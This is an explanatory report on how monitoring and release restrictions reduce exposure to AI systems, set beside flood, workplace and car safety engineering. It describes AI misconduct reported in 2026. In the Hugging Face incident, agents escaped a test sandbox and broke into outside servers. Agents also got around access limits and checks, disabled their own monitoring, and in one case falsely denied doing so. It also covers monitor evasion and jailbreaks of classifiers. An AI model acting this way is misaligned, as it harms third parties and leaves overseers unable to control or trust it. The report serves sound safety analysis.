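An investigator told legislators that the camp had time to act, but that neither the adults nor the college-age counsellors were prepared or organised enough to use it (The Texas Tribune, 2026). With the plans and training that state law required, campers could have walked safely to high ground, according to a Reuters article on the findings in the Miami Herald. Instead, teenage counsellors and the girls in their care stayed in place. The counsellors also had no way to reach the camp's owners during the flood, which legislators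 promised to address in their next session (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

Monitoring was also imperfect, and the state's emergency management chief complained that the forecasts had understated the rain. But a warning went out while there was still time to leave, and the later failures were mainly in communication and preparedness. A more accurate forecast would have helped Camp Mystic only if someone there had been ready to act on it.

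The location of the cabins mattered too. Flash floods had struck this river many times, and one had hit the camp in 1932. Girls sleeping in cabins on high ground would not have needed a warning or an evacuation. Texas has since passed laws that require camps to have better emergency plans and, with some exceptions, bar the state from licensing camps with cabins in a flood plain.

Evacuation can also put people in danger if it starts late. In July 1987, ten teenagers from a church camp drowned near Comfort, further down the same river, when floodwater caught the vehicles evacuating them.

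### The safe-development paradox

Protecting a dangerous place can attract more people to it. When a levee, an embankment that holds back a river, makes the land beside it flood less often, people build more there and lose more when water does come over the top. Researchers often trace the idea of this "levee effect" to the geographer Gilbert White's *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), which criticised the American reliance on dams and levees.

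The planning scholar Raymond Burby named this the safe-development paradox in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. One of his main pieces of evidence was how officials had justified the city's levees. The US government approved stronger levees after Hurricane Betsy in 1965, but protecting existing buildings accounted for only about a fifth of the expected benefits. The rest depended on new development on the land the levees would protect, so officials were counting additional exposure as a benefit of flood protection.

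Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, and the number of houses behind it then grows from 100 to 2,000. Before the levee, an average of 5 houses flooded each year (100 ÷ 20). Afterwards the average is 10 (2,000 ÷ 200), even though each house is ten times less likely to flood. Each flood also does more damage, because it reaches 2,000 houses instead of 100.

Building does not always grow this much, and when it doesn't, a levee can still reduce total losses. It is hard to show how much growth a levee causes, because governments tend to protect places they already expect to grow. Levees protect more than $1.3 trillion of assets in the United States, and Johnson and colleagues cite a D grade that the country's civil engineers gave the levees for their condition.

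The coastal programme provides better evidence that public protection influences where people build, because researchers could compare land under the policy with similar land outside it. When the government withdrew insurance and aid, much less building followed. Insurance and levees work differently, but both make it less expensive to live somewhere dangerous. Monitoring could similarly increase exposure if it makes developers or customers comfortable with using an AI system more widely.

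### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers at factories and building sites also have a usual order of measures, called the hierarchy of controls. The version from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) has five levels, ranked from most to least effective. The examples below are for a workshop that cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent.

| Level | What it does | Example |
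|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard | Buy parts that need no cleaning |
| Substitution | Replaces it with something safer | Clean with soapy water |
| Engineering controls | Separate people from the hazard | Enclose the cleaning tank |
| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Limit each worker's hours at the tank |
| Personal protective equipment | Protects the worker's body | Provide respirators |

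The measures near the top work even when a worker is tired, new or in a hurry, while those near the bottom depend on people doing the right thing on every shift. The ML safety agenda's chemical-plant example fits this order fairly well, with milder chemicals near the top, distance in the middle and protective clothing at the bottom.

The NIOSH version has no separate level for monitoring. Warning signs and alarms usually count as administrative controls, because they work by changing what people do. The American standard for safety management, ANSI/ASSP Z10, lists warnings separately, but below engineering controls. ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery, reserves warnings for risks that remain after designers have made the machine safer and added guards.

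A monitor can rank higher than a warning if it acts by itself. A light curtain, for example, is a row of light beams in front of a machine such as a metal press. When a hand breaks a beam, the machine stops. Although the light curtain depends on a sensor, engineers treat it as an engineering control because it needs no decision from the operator. A lamp that lit up when a hand came too close would use much the same sensor, but it would only be a warning.

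Workplaces also monitor exposure. Under the US rule on lead in general industry, employers must keep the lead in the air workers breathe to an average of no more than 50 micrograms per cubic metre over an eight-hour shift. If the average reaches 30 micrograms, the action level, they must repeat their measurements regularly. If it exceeds 50, they must reduce it, starting with measures such as ventilation and changes in working practice.

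### Detection scores in failure analysis

Manufacturers often give detection a score of its own. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways in which each part of a product or process could fail. They traditionally rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence, meaning how often its cause arises, and for detection. A high detection score means that the failure is hard to catch. They then multiply the ratings:

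Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose engineers rate the risk of a cracked brake hose 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detection, which multiply to a risk priority number of 216. If the factory adds a pressure test that finds nearly all cracked hoses, the detection score might fall to 2 and the risk priority number to 54. Hoses crack as often as before, and a crack on the road is just as dangerous, but fewer cracked hoses leave the factory.

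Detection here mostly means catching a fault before the product reaches a customer. If the factory throws away the cracked hoses that the test finds, fewer drivers encounter them, so the test reduces exposure in the ordinary sense, although FMEA has no separate score for exposure. The AI provider's formula that scores how easily people can detect a hazard works similarly.

Multiplying the scores can also rank a minor failure above a deadly one. A deadly failure with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, while a minor one with 3, 5 and 6 gets 90. In 2019, the American and German car industry associations replaced the multiplied score in their joint handbook with a table of priorities that gives severity the most weight. They also added a form of FMEA for faults that arise while customers are driving. It rates monitoring together with the system's response, so detecting a fault improves the rating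 little if the car can't do anything useful about it.

### Exposure and control in car safety standards

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, has separate ratings for exposure and for people's ability to react. Engineers imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation and give it three ratings:

- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
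- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and depends on how often or how long a car is in that situation. E2 covers situations that take up less than 1% of driving time, E3 those that take up 1% to 10%, and E4 those that take up more than 10%.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and depends on whether drivers or other people can avoid the harm by reacting in time. At C3, fewer than 90% can.

The ratings together determine how strict the safety requirements are, from ordinary quality management up through levels A, B, C and D. If none of the ratings is zero, their sum determines the level. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D.

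Suppose a fault could make a car brake hard on a motorway. Engineers might rate its severity S3, its exposure E4 and its controllability C3. These ratings add up to 10, which requires level D. If the fault could happen only while the car was towing a trailer, which most cars rarely do, exposure might fall to E2, lowering the requirement to level B. If most drivers could safely override the braking, the controllability rating would fall instead. A dashboard warning that gives drivers time to react would also affect controllability rather than exposure, because the car is still on the motorway.

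Exposure in ISO 26262 covers only the time each car spends in a risky situation. Engineers may not lower the exposure rating just because few cars will have the system. This makes sense for deciding how safe each car must be, but it leaves out the number of people exposed, so a fault gets the same rating whether it affects ten cars or ten thousand.

Under the standard, engineers work out how long a fault can last before it could cause a hazardous event, and the car has to detect the fault automatically and respond within that time. If the limit is 100 milliseconds, a monitor that takes 60 milliseconds to detect the fault leaves 40 for the car to reach a safe state, while one that takes 150 is too slow even if it detects every fault.

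ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a driver-assistance system can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. A camera may work as designed and still fail to detect lane markings under snow. ISO 21448, a related standard from 2022, covers these limitations, along with misuse that designers can reasonably foresee. Its remedies include improving the system, restricting what it does, handing control back to the driver, and making misuse less likely.

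If a lane-keeping system's camera fails in snow, the maker could train the system on more snowy roads or fit a better sensor. The maker could also have the system switch off in snow or work only on certain roads. These restrictions don't help the camera see through snow, but they reduce exposure, in the terms of ISO 26262, because the car spends less time relying on the camera where it fails.

Some restrictions need monitoring to enforce them. A driving system that must switch off in snow has to detect the snow, and it may fail to do so for the same reason it can't detect the lane markings. A restriction to certain roads needs an accurate map and a reliable position. A speed limit is easier to enforce because the car already measures its speed.

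## When does monitoring an AI system reduce exposure, and how well has it worked?

Monitoring reduces exposure to an AI system only if several things happen in order. A hazard appears, the monitor flags it, a person or a program responds, and the response takes effect before the harm does. Early warning systems for floods depend on a similar chain, which can break after a perfectly good warning. For AI systems, a simple formula captures most of it:

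Share of harm prevented = detection rate × share of detections acted on in time

Suppose a monitor detects 90% of an agent's harmful actions, and the operators act in time on half of those. This prevents 45% of the harm. A monitor that detects 99% would raise this only to 49.5%. If the operators instead acted in time on 90% of detections, they would prevent 81% of the harm with the original monitor.

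The formula assumes that every harmful action does the same amount of harm and that a timely response prevents all of it. If the monitor tends to miss the worst actions, the true figure is lower than 45%. If the harm builds up slowly, even a late response prevents some of it.

A monitor also can't detect harmful actions that take place where it isn't running. Its detection rate is therefore the share of harmful actions it covers multiplied by the share of those it catches. If a monitor covers half of all harmful actions and catches 90% of those, its detection rate is 45%.

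A response is in time only if

time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm

ISO 26262 applies the same test to faults in cars, which respond to them automatically. Many AI monitors still depend on a person to read an alert and respond, which takes minutes or hours.

### Inspecting, blocking and alerting

Developers can look for hazards before release, just before each action, or after an action has begun. They have the most time before release but the least evidence, because nobody has yet seen how the system behaves in real use.

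A blocking monitor checks an action before the agent carries it out. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode called auto-review that does this. According to an August 2026 technical report from OpenAI, when the agent tries to do something that needs extra permission, a second model reviews the request and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm. Blocking an action doesn't require a person to be available. However, the review delays each action it checks and interrupts the work whenever the reviewer wrongly objects.

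Other monitors review an agent's work while it keeps running. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation if it finds a problem. Because the agent does not wait for the review, it may finish a harmful action before the system stops the conversation, and stopping does not undo that action. For some types of request, the system only sends an alert, and the developer has to stop the conversation. The system does not cover one of OpenAI's interfaces. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

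Monitoring prevents more harm the sooner it leads to an agent being stopped. Suppose an agent starts deleting a company's folders by mistake, one a minute. The company loses no folders if a monitor blocks the first deletion, three if the monitor stops the agent after three minutes, and 30 if an employee answers an alert after half an hour.

Alerts are still useful for catching conduct that shows up only across several actions. A person reviewing an alert can also judge whether a strange-looking action was what the user wanted, which an automatic block may get wrong. But false alarms use up reviewers' limited time.

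### The arithmetic of false alarms

Alarm fatigue can set in even when a monitor wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless actions, because harmless actions can far outnumber harmful ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a month, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones. It would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones each month.

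At 10 minutes per alarm, staff spend about 168 hours a month checking alarms, roughly one full-time job. If the reviewer dismisses 3 of the 9 real alarms or reaches them too late, the company prevents 6 of the 10 harmful actions, although its monitor detected 9.

A less sensitive monitor could do better. If it caught only 70% of the harmful actions but wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the others, the reviewer would get 7 true alarms and about 100 false ones. A reviewer who handled all of these carefully and promptly would prevent 7 harmful actions, one more than before. Customers therefore need developers to report the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate.

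The same arithmetic applies to automatic blocking, but the drawback is different. The first monitor would stop 1,000 legitimate actions a month. Users might accept this, or they might ask the company to turn the monitor off.

The problem grows with scale, because at the same error rate a laboratory whose agents take a billion actions a month would get about a million false alarms. Küsters makes a similar objection to chain-of-thought monitoring in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. In this kind of monitoring, a second system reads the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Küsters argues that it offers little practical protection, because recognising misbehaviour in the record of one run is different from raising useful alarms across millions of runs. This is a good objection to any monitor with a high false-alarm rate, but rates vary widely, and OpenAI has published some figures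 from a system that works at this scale.

### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI reported on a monitor for the coding agents its employees use. Over five months the monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task), according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from employees deliberately provoking misbehaviour to test the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden plan.

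OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed the moderate alerts, about 200 a month, which is few enough for people to read properly. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most about 1 trajectory in 20,000 led to a moderate alert. So Küsters's objection does not rule out monitoring at this scale, at least for coding work inside one company.

It is much harder to know how many harmful actions the monitor missed. OpenAI's main evidence is that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as others they might not have noticed. That is encouraging, but employees probably report the misbehaviour that is easiest to see, which may also be the easiest for the monitor to detect. The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of reports. If employees had reported 20 cases, for instance, a monitor that missed 14% of such cases would still have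 about a 1 in 20 chance of catching them all.

The monitor also checked actions after the agents had taken them, so a reviewer who opened an alert could only prevent a repetition or limit the consequences. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster system could eventually check actions beforehand.

### A long-running agent that OpenAI paused

Another OpenAI model is a better example of the whole chain working. It could work on a problem by itself for very long periods, and it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI monitored it in a limited internal trial and found unwanted behaviour that the tests before deployment had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

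In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service. But the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model did so after spending an hour getting past the limits on its outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

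The leaked material was a useful training method, so the harm was slight. But the response came too late to undo the leak, and closing the post would have helped no more if the post had contained a customer's records.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automatic check blocked it, it found a way around the check. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that judged actions one at a time would have had trouble detecting what the model was doing overall.

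OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt users less often.

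To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was an attempt to reach other employees' machines without a good reason. The replays are fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to these same failures and the model did not always repeat them. OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

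Monitoring reduced exposure here because someone noticed the problem and had the authority to stop using the model. Keeping the model in a limited internal trial also helped, because fewer people and systems were in contact with it while OpenAI learned how it behaved. OpenAI credits both measures, and their effects can't be separated in this case.

On 20 July, the day OpenAI published this account, its investigators found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry.

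### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents escaped and looked elsewhere for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages, and 700 took part in the attack, according to IT Pro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

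OpenAI had several chances to stop them. The dates below come from the company's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI detected | Response | Harm already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was | Agents had reached outside systems |
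| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Agents had gained administrator access to an internal software service |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the same service failed | Responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July | Agents had held that access for nine days |
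| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later | Agents had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July |

By the time of the last alert, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and keys for Hugging Face's systems. They had also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products.

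The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face. The alert was genuine, and responders correctly traced it to the test and to the agents' message board, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the alert as one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

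Stopping that one run might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI responded firmly on 5 July, but the agents found another way out within three days of the service coming back. Closing one route is a weaker response than stopping the model until its developers understand what happened. OpenAI might have chosen the stronger response on 5 July if the people in charge had known what the team had seen in May.

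Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents had caused it. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI connected the incident with its tests on 20 July, told the public on 21 July, and stopped all use of the main model on 25 July.

The last alert shows how much agents can do between a successful detection and the response. The tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Five and a half hours is not slow for people who have to work out what an unfamiliar alarm means. In that time, however, the agents read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself, and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure.

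The chain-of-thought monitors that OpenAI used for its coding agents were not running on these tests, so they could not detect any of this activity. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour by studying the incident, so success on the same incident is weaker evidence that they work. A day is plenty of time for responders to stop the run, but the alert does not help if they decide to let it continue, as they did on 27 June.

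Auto-review might have done more, because it checks actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI ran it on a sample of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This result is also preliminary and comes from records of a known incident. The agents were very persistent and would probably have tried something else if blocked.

OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in evaluations. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

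The second half-hour reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it, whereas under the new rule a severe alert stops the activity unless somebody finds a good reason to continue. This will interrupt more harmless work, and the rule will last only if severe alerts are rare enough for researchers to tolerate the pauses. OpenAI is also working on shutting down severe cases automatically, and it has tightened the isolation of its research systems.

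According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, the extra monitoring adds 20% to computing costs. That cost is ongoing, and a company under competitive pressure may be tempted to leave some of its systems uncovered, as OpenAI did with these tests.

### The Australian Medicare portal

An earlier breach went unnoticed for much longer. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the Australian government gave to parliament:

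- **12 August:** by this date, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it. They found it in a retrospective review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** the agency's security staff noticed the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
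- **15 September:** they confirmed that the website had a vulnerability.

The Prime Minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity and AI safety bodies learned of the breach nine days after the email and three months after the agent entered the website.

Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had reached non-public files as well as public ones. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, but that there was no evidence it had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its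 response better.

Monitoring did not prevent the breach, because nobody detected it until it was over. The visit was short and the agent had finished its work by then, so the formula's share of detections acted on in time is zero.

The late discovery still had some value, because the agent had found a real weakness in a government website, and anyone else could have used it. Services Australia received no warning for 83 days, and for the last 29 of those days OpenAI had already recorded the incident. Prompt notification could not have undone the agent's visit, but it would have let Services Australia start fixing the flaw sooner and reduced the website's exposure to other attackers.

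The people affected by an AI system may therefore depend on its developer for a warning. In this case, OpenAI sent the warning to a general inbox that the agency checked once a day. These delays were unrelated to how well OpenAI's monitors could recognise misbehaviour.

Other developers besides OpenAI have also found such incidents late. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs and named the models involved. The Next Web considers this better disclosure than is normal in the industry, but it came with a five-month lag. Such reviews are useful for learning how often a model misbehaves and for improving the next monitor, but they are too slow to protect whoever was in contact with the model at the time.

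### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which an agent caused monitoring to fail during internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat service, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed the monitor from a program it was moving. The agent then told the user it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

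The first agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and the second on GPT-6 Astra. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with its monitoring switched off. The company did not count the two incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The direct harm was reduced oversight, since the security team would not have received alerts it relied on.

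Both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI suggests this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too intent on finishing the task. It says it has no satisfying explanation yet, and it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Over-persistence is a less natural explanation for the false denial, though a single case is weak evidence.

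The agents' motive matters for predicting what they will do next, but the effect on exposure is much the same whatever the motive. A monitor's detection rate usually comes from tests in which the monitor is running. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful actions in those tests, but agents turn it off in 5% of their sessions. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, the overall detection rate is 85.5%. But an agent that overrides one safeguard may be more likely to override others. If half of all harmful actions happen in the unmonitored sessions, the overall detection rate is 45%.

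False denials add to the problem because users may rely on an agent's own account of its work. If the agent says the monitor is still in place, the user has less reason to check. It is safer to get the answer from a separate system, such as one that raises an alarm when a monitor stops reporting.

Newer models may also be harder to monitor even when a monitor is running. In adversarial tests, most of which instructed the models to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that its Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors, although overall they were less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The hazard may therefore be falling while detection becomes less reliable, so an operator cannot judge whether a model has become safer to use only from how often it breaks restrictions.

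OpenAI says it is making its monitoring harder for models to disable. The most dependable way to do this is to run the monitor where the agent has no permission to change it, which means limiting what the agent can access.

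## What happens to exposure when a model's release or permitted uses are restricted?

A developer that withholds a model, or a government that bans one of its uses, can reduce exposure without first detecting a fault. But it is hard to keep the model from people who would misuse it for long enough. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all held back powerful models from the public, largely because the models were so good at finding ways to break into computers, but Google opened its model to everyone 13 days later.

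### Five kinds of restriction

| Restriction | What it involves | Who can still come into contact with the model |
|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer keeps the model for itself | Its staff, and any outside system the model can reach |
| Vetted users only | The developer checks people or organisations before giving them access | Approved users, and anyone who gets in through them |
| Staged release | The developer starts with few users or a weaker version, then widens access | More people at each stage |
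| Banned uses | The developer or a law forbids certain purposes | Everyone whom the permitted uses affect |
| Withdrawal | The developer takes back a model it has released | Anyone who kept a copy |

The table runs from strictest to loosest, except for withdrawal. Withdrawal can be as strict as no release once it takes effect, but it comes last because people have already had contact with the model by then.

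OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. In February it published a small version and held back the largest, citing possible misuse for fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had published a replica in August, and after that the delay did little to stop anyone willing to look for a substitute.

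GPT-2's release was also irreversible, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) proposed that developers keep the weights private and let people use a model only through a controlled interface, such as an online service. The developer can then turn away some users, block some requests and change these restrictions later.

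In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams describe what a developer could do if a danger comes to light after a model's release. The developer could limit who uses the model, how often, for what and with which features, or shut it down entirely. They advise developers to keep control over access and to plan for these steps beforehand. Like monitoring, these corrections depend on somebody finding the danger and acting on it in time.

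### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

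Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software, the free, shared code that most programs rely on. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

The people most exposed to a model like this are the billions whose software a criminal could attack with it, rather than its users. Anthropic reduced their exposure by keeping the model away from criminals. This restriction was meant to give its partners time to repair flaws in the software, and those repairs reduced people's vulnerability.

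In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that the partners had used that time to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Repairs were much slower, especially in open-source software. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by 22 May, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, and a patch took two weeks on average. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep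 up.

Anthropic also had difficulty keeping the model within the approved group. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that a few people in a private Discord chat gained access on the day of the announcement. One worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from leaked information about the company's past practices. They had reportedly used it since, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its systems (Tech Brew, 2026).

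David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies. A simple calculation supports his reasoning. If 50 organisations each gave 100 people access, and each person independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. With 200 organisations, it would be about 86%.

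Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but this is a guess. A leak to a handful of people is a failure of vetting, but it gives far fewer potential attackers access than a public release would.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicts that many other AI companies will have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

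### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A public version followed on 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement. Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards against misuse, was available to anyone, while Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went only to approved partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* notes how quickly Anthropic went from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version.

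Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable's abilities into a competing model, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Fable's release therefore replaced a limit on who could use the model with a limit on what they could use it for. Contact with the model grew from the staff of about 200 organisations to, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people. Their contact with its most dangerous abilities depended on whether the classifiers recognised a harmful request. A monitor enforces this kind of use restriction, so the restriction can fail in the same ways as the monitor.

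The main danger is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours rather than just one. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks ruling them out is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. To help catch them, it keeps records of all use of these models for 30 days.

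### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The order was meant to restrict foreigners' access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need their own ways to check nationality.

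The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile users could bypass the safeguards.

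The models came back in stages:

- **26 June:** the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.
- **30 June:** it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. The Commerce Secretary wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
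- **1 July:** Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide. It was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, to share information about serious jailbreaks, and to work with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a common scale for rating jailbreak severity. The proposed scale would rate jailbreaks by how much new ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them.

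### Did the order reduce exposure?

Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former Facebook security chief, said that almost nobody in his industry believed the order had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He thought the order would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

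Anthropic's tests support Stamos's factual claims. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable. Every model Anthropic tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and Stamos works for an AI security company. But government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

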